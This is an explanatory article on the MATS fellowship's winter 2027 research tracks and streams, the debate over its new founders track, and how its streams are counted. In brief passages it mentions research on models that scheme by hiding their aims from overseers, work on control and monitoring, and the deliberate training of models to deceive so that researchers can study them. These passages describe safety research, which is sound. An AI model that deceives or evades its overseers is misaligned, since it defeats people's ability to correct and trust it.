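Fellows in the Empirical track use experiments to study how safe AI models are and how to make them safer. MATS wants people who can run machine-learning experiments quickly and know which ones are worth running. It gives education and seniority less weight here than in other tracks, and past fellows have ranged from undergraduates to senior industry researchers. Fellows should be able to explain why their work would reduce the risk from the most advanced models, not only why it would make a good paper. By the end, they should have produced a paper, a set of evaluations, an open-source tool or a technical report.

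Nathan Lambert, who used to lead post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, has a stream on character training, which shapes the personality and values a model displays. The projects suggested on his MATS page include a test that would show during training whether a model is learning to follow its developer's written specification. A stream at Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people overseeing it. The mentors don't think current models are schemers, but they want to know how future ones could become schemers and whether greater capability makes this more likely.

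The Theory track covers questions that experiments may not settle. MATS looks for people who are very good at formal reasoning, and prefers to see this in their written work rather than their qualifications. Fellows produce proofs, papers or conceptual write-ups.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her colleague Orr Paradise have a stream on when AI systems can prove that their outputs are correct. They use probabilistic proof systems, which let a checker with little computing power test a claim from a much more powerful prover without repeating the prover's work. The checker is very unlikely to accept a false claim. Their papers often combine a theorem with an experiment, which probably explains why MATS also lists the stream under Empirical. Patrick Butlin's stream on AI welfare is in both tracks too, although its description mentions no experiments. It covers what something needs to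 matter morally for its own sake, and how people could tell whether an AI system has it.

### Policy, strategy and security

The Policy and Governance track covers how governments, companies and international bodies govern advanced AI, and how they should. MATS expects decisions made in the next 6 to 12 months to affect AI oversight for years. It wants fellows who reason and write clearly, and expects their memos and papers to be useful to regulators, standards bodies and AI companies. One stream, run by Patricia Paskov and Miles Brundage of AVERI, covers AI auditing and standards for evaluations. Another covers checks and balances. Its fellows might work out how the US Congress could still oversee an executive branch that AI had made much faster, perhaps by using AI auditors designed to protect private information.

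MATS also lists the checks-and-balances stream under Strategy and Forecasting, a track on how the transition to advanced AI will unfold and what people could do now to improve the outcome. According to MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting*, fellows need to be comfortable making probabilistic claims from limited evidence. They produce forecasts, scenarios and strategic analyses. Their backgrounds may be in economics, history or international relations as well as computer science.

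The best-known stream in this track belongs to the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. Its projects range from modelling when advanced AI will arrive and how quickly it will then improve to the governance of space. The Civilizational Alignment stream starts from public choice theory, which uses economics to study how voters and governments behave, and tries to extend it to a world where AIs can compete with humans.

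Systems Security deals with the chips, data centres and software that advanced AI runs on. MATS argues that even successful alignment research will achieve little if someone can steal a model's weights or tamper with the computers that train it. MATS distinguishes the track from work on jailbreaks, which people also call AI security. Applicants need deep expertise in a field such as cryptography, security engineering or chip design, but they don't have to know machine learning. Fellows produce security audits, prototype defences, demonstrations of attacks or proposals for verification.

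One stream in the track, the SL5 Task Force, plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with leading AI companies. SL5 is the highest of five security levels for AI developers, and is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The task force thinks the companies will need the technology within one or two years. Another stream looks for unexpected ways for information to enter or leave data-centre hardware, including its power supplies and cooling equipment. Such a channel could let an attacker steal information or an inspector check compliance with an agreement.

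### Why MATS added a biosecurity track

The Biosecurity track aims to prevent catastrophic biological risks as AI advances. MATS wrote that it was launching the track "because the threat model has shifted". AI models built for biology are improving, general-purpose models are giving more help with laboratory work, and MATS thinks dangerous capabilities may arrive too soon for existing defences to cope. It wants technical work that could make a real difference within 6 to 12 months.

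In May 2026, MATS listed six research areas: detecting pathogens, developing medical countermeasures, screening orders for synthetic DNA, physical protection, policy and forecasting, and testing and safeguarding biological AI models. Suitable applicants might come from biology, public health, engineering or machine learning. MATS says it learns more from how they think about the threat than from their credentials. Fellows produce papers, evaluations, prototypes or policy analyses, and agree early with their mentors on how to handle findings that could be dangerous to publish.

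Some of this work was already part of MATS in summer 2026, when the Empirical track had at least one stream on biological risk. A machine-learning researcher could have joined that stream without a separate track. But the stream on physical protection, which covers subjects such as stockpiles of protective equipment, would not have fit any of the summer tracks.

Funding may also have played a part. Three of the mentors work at Coefficient Giving, according to their MATS biographies, and it supplies most of MATS's money. This doesn't show that Coefficient Giving asked for the track. It has its own biosecurity team, so it is also an obvious place to look for mentors.

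### The argument about founders

MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* justifies the other new track by arguing that AI safety has too few people who can manage its promising ideas and too few organisations that can put its money to use. The track is for founders, capable generalists, and field-builders (people who recruit, train or connect others). Fellows spend the programme building something new, with weekly advice from people who have done it before.

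A fellow in the stream at BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, has one or two weeks to decide what to build and the rest of the programme to build it. Eleos AI Research, a non-profit working on AI welfare, wants generalists to run events or strengthen its operations. The mentor from the forecasting platform Metaculus is happy to support a fellow who wants to publish a paper, but isn't personally interested in papers.

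Kidd had already made the general case in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He argued that researchers and prolific writers get more status than people who start or run organisations, and that researchers are often better paid too, so talented potential founders choose research or leave. He also thought temperament added to the problem, because people who worry about AI catastrophe tend to be cautious and sceptical, while founders need an appetite for risk. He blamed grantmakers as well for holding back the growth of young organisations, sometimes deliberately.

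Kidd's numbers came from MATS. Applications from mentors were growing 1.5-fold a year and applications from fellows even faster, but the number of researchers at work was growing only 1.25-fold. At that rate the field would be about six times larger after eight years, but Kidd was thinking of growth between 10-fold and 100-fold. He acknowledged that he had less evidence than he would have liked and that, as a founder, he had an obvious conflict of interest.

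The strongest reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. He also wanted more people to start organisations, but objected to growth as the reason. Kidd had argued that growth need not lower the quality of the field, since grantmakers and training programmes could keep their standards high. Habryka answered that filtering gets harder as more people try to get in. Some of those turned away will feel that the field owes them something and will work on looking like good candidates, so selectors will learn less from applications about who is good.

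He also thought that founders in AI safety need to understand their field better than founders elsewhere, because market forces won't correct them. He said they should already have shown this in public writing, or have spent a long time with a mentor who has that understanding. Otherwise he expected many young founders to end up selling training environments to large AI companies, which he thought would probably make things worse. Kidd knew of only two companies that did this, and about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety. Habryka replied that selling environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that there would soon be many more such companies.

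They also disagreed about MATS itself. Habryka thought the typical participant had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half of participants could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd rejected this, noting that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved. Habryka replied that he would also expect the acceptance rate to fall if more people were trying to game the process. He suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted only machine-learning skill. Kidd largely accepted that explanation but thought the change was good. Better data on ratings would not have settled much, because the two men wanted different things from fellows.

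The track partly meets Habryka's objection, since new founders work under experienced ones. He is now a mentor in it, with a stream on AI tools for safety researchers and ways for funders to coordinate. But MATS still decides who gets in, and he had distrusted its selection. The track's first fellows finished on 4 December 2026, too recently for anyone to know what they will build.

### How many streams are there?

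MATS was still editing the winter 2027 list in November, so the totals depend on the version. Of two versions from that month, the longer has 82 listings of 62 distinct streams, and the shorter has 74 listings of 56 streams.

| Track | Listings, longer version | Of these, also in another track | Listings, shorter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 37 | 13 | 34 |
| Policy and Governance | 12 | 4 | 11 |
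| Biosecurity | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Founding and Field-Building | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Strategy and Forecasting | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Theory | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Systems Security | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| All listings | 82 | 39 | 74 |

In the longer version, 18 streams appear in two tracks. Another, run by Matthew Gentzel and mainly about strategic threats such as nuclear weapons and AI-enabled influence, appears in three. Adding up the seven columns would therefore overstate the number of streams by almost a third.

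Cross-listing matters most for the small tracks. Seven of the nine Biosecurity streams are also listed under Empirical, which leaves two that are only in Biosecurity. Theory also has only two streams of its own, those of the Alignment Research Center and Richard Ngo. Strategy and Forecasting has seven streams, of which two are unshared and three are also in Policy and Governance, so the split of the old Policy and Strategy track left considerable overlap. Empirical would still be the largest track without the shared streams, with 24.

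The totals also don't show how many fellows a track has, because streams vary widely in size. MATS's *Anthropic* lists eleven mentors in a single stream. Gentzel has three listings on the tracks page and Anthropic has one, but Anthropic could easily take several times as many fellows.

The number of streams can change for administrative reasons. In summer 2026, researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitched projects to the same fellows in a "megastream". For winter 2027, Anthropic and Redwood have separate listings. A split like that adds a stream to the count even if nobody new is mentoring. The counts of fellows that MATS published for winter 2024-25 avoid this problem.

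### Sorting the Empirical streams by topic

Empirical now covers three of the old topic tracks: interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control. The longer list has 37 Empirical streams. Seven are on biosecurity, and the table leaves them out because some evaluate dangerous capabilities and others develop defences, so they would not all fit under one heading. The table sorts 15 of the other 30 by topic, using the descriptions and labels MATS has published for them.

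| Topic | Streams |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Neel Nanda; Paul Riechers and Adam Shai |
| Evaluations | AI Village |
| Oversight and control | UK AI Security Institute (control); Apollo Research (monitors); Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise |
| Several subjects | Anthropic; Transluce; Team Shard |
| None of the three | Nathan Lambert; Apollo Research (scheming); Patrick Butlin; Andrew Saxe and Nischal Mainali; Daniel Kang; Juniper Ventures |

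Six streams fit one topic and nine don't, though some of these decisions are debatable. Goldwasser and Paradise are under oversight because they study how to check the work of a system one doesn't trust, but a stricter reader could say they belong to none of the three topics. That would leave ten streams that don't fit. The scheming stream could count as evaluations, since it may measure how models tend to behave, and that change alone would leave eight.

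In summer 2026, by contrast, the unsigned analysis of MATS's application data put 31 of 34 Empirical streams into the same three topics. The analyst gave almost every stream a main topic, even where the fit was loose, so the difference doesn't show that the research changed that much in half a year. The 15 streams here also include all six that MATS shares between Empirical and a track other than Biosecurity. Four of those six fit none of the topics, since they are about AI welfare, the mathematics of learning, security, and starting companies. Of the nine streams that are only under Empirical, four fit a topic.

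So the exercise can't show what share of the track works on interpretability, or whether that share is rising. It does show that the old topics would divide some of the track's largest groups. Of Anthropic's eleven mentors, nine have MATS's label for control, five for evaluations and three for interpretability. MATS's *Team Shard* gives Alex Turner labels for interpretability, agent foundations and alignment training, which would once have put him in at least two tracks.

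A newer label, "Misalignment Science", covers these groups better. Ten of the eleven Anthropic mentors have it, as does Alex Cloud of Team Shard. At Anthropic, this work includes training models to deceive or misbehave so that researchers can study which parts of training cause the problem. Such a project may need interpretability to find the cause and evaluations to measure the behaviour.
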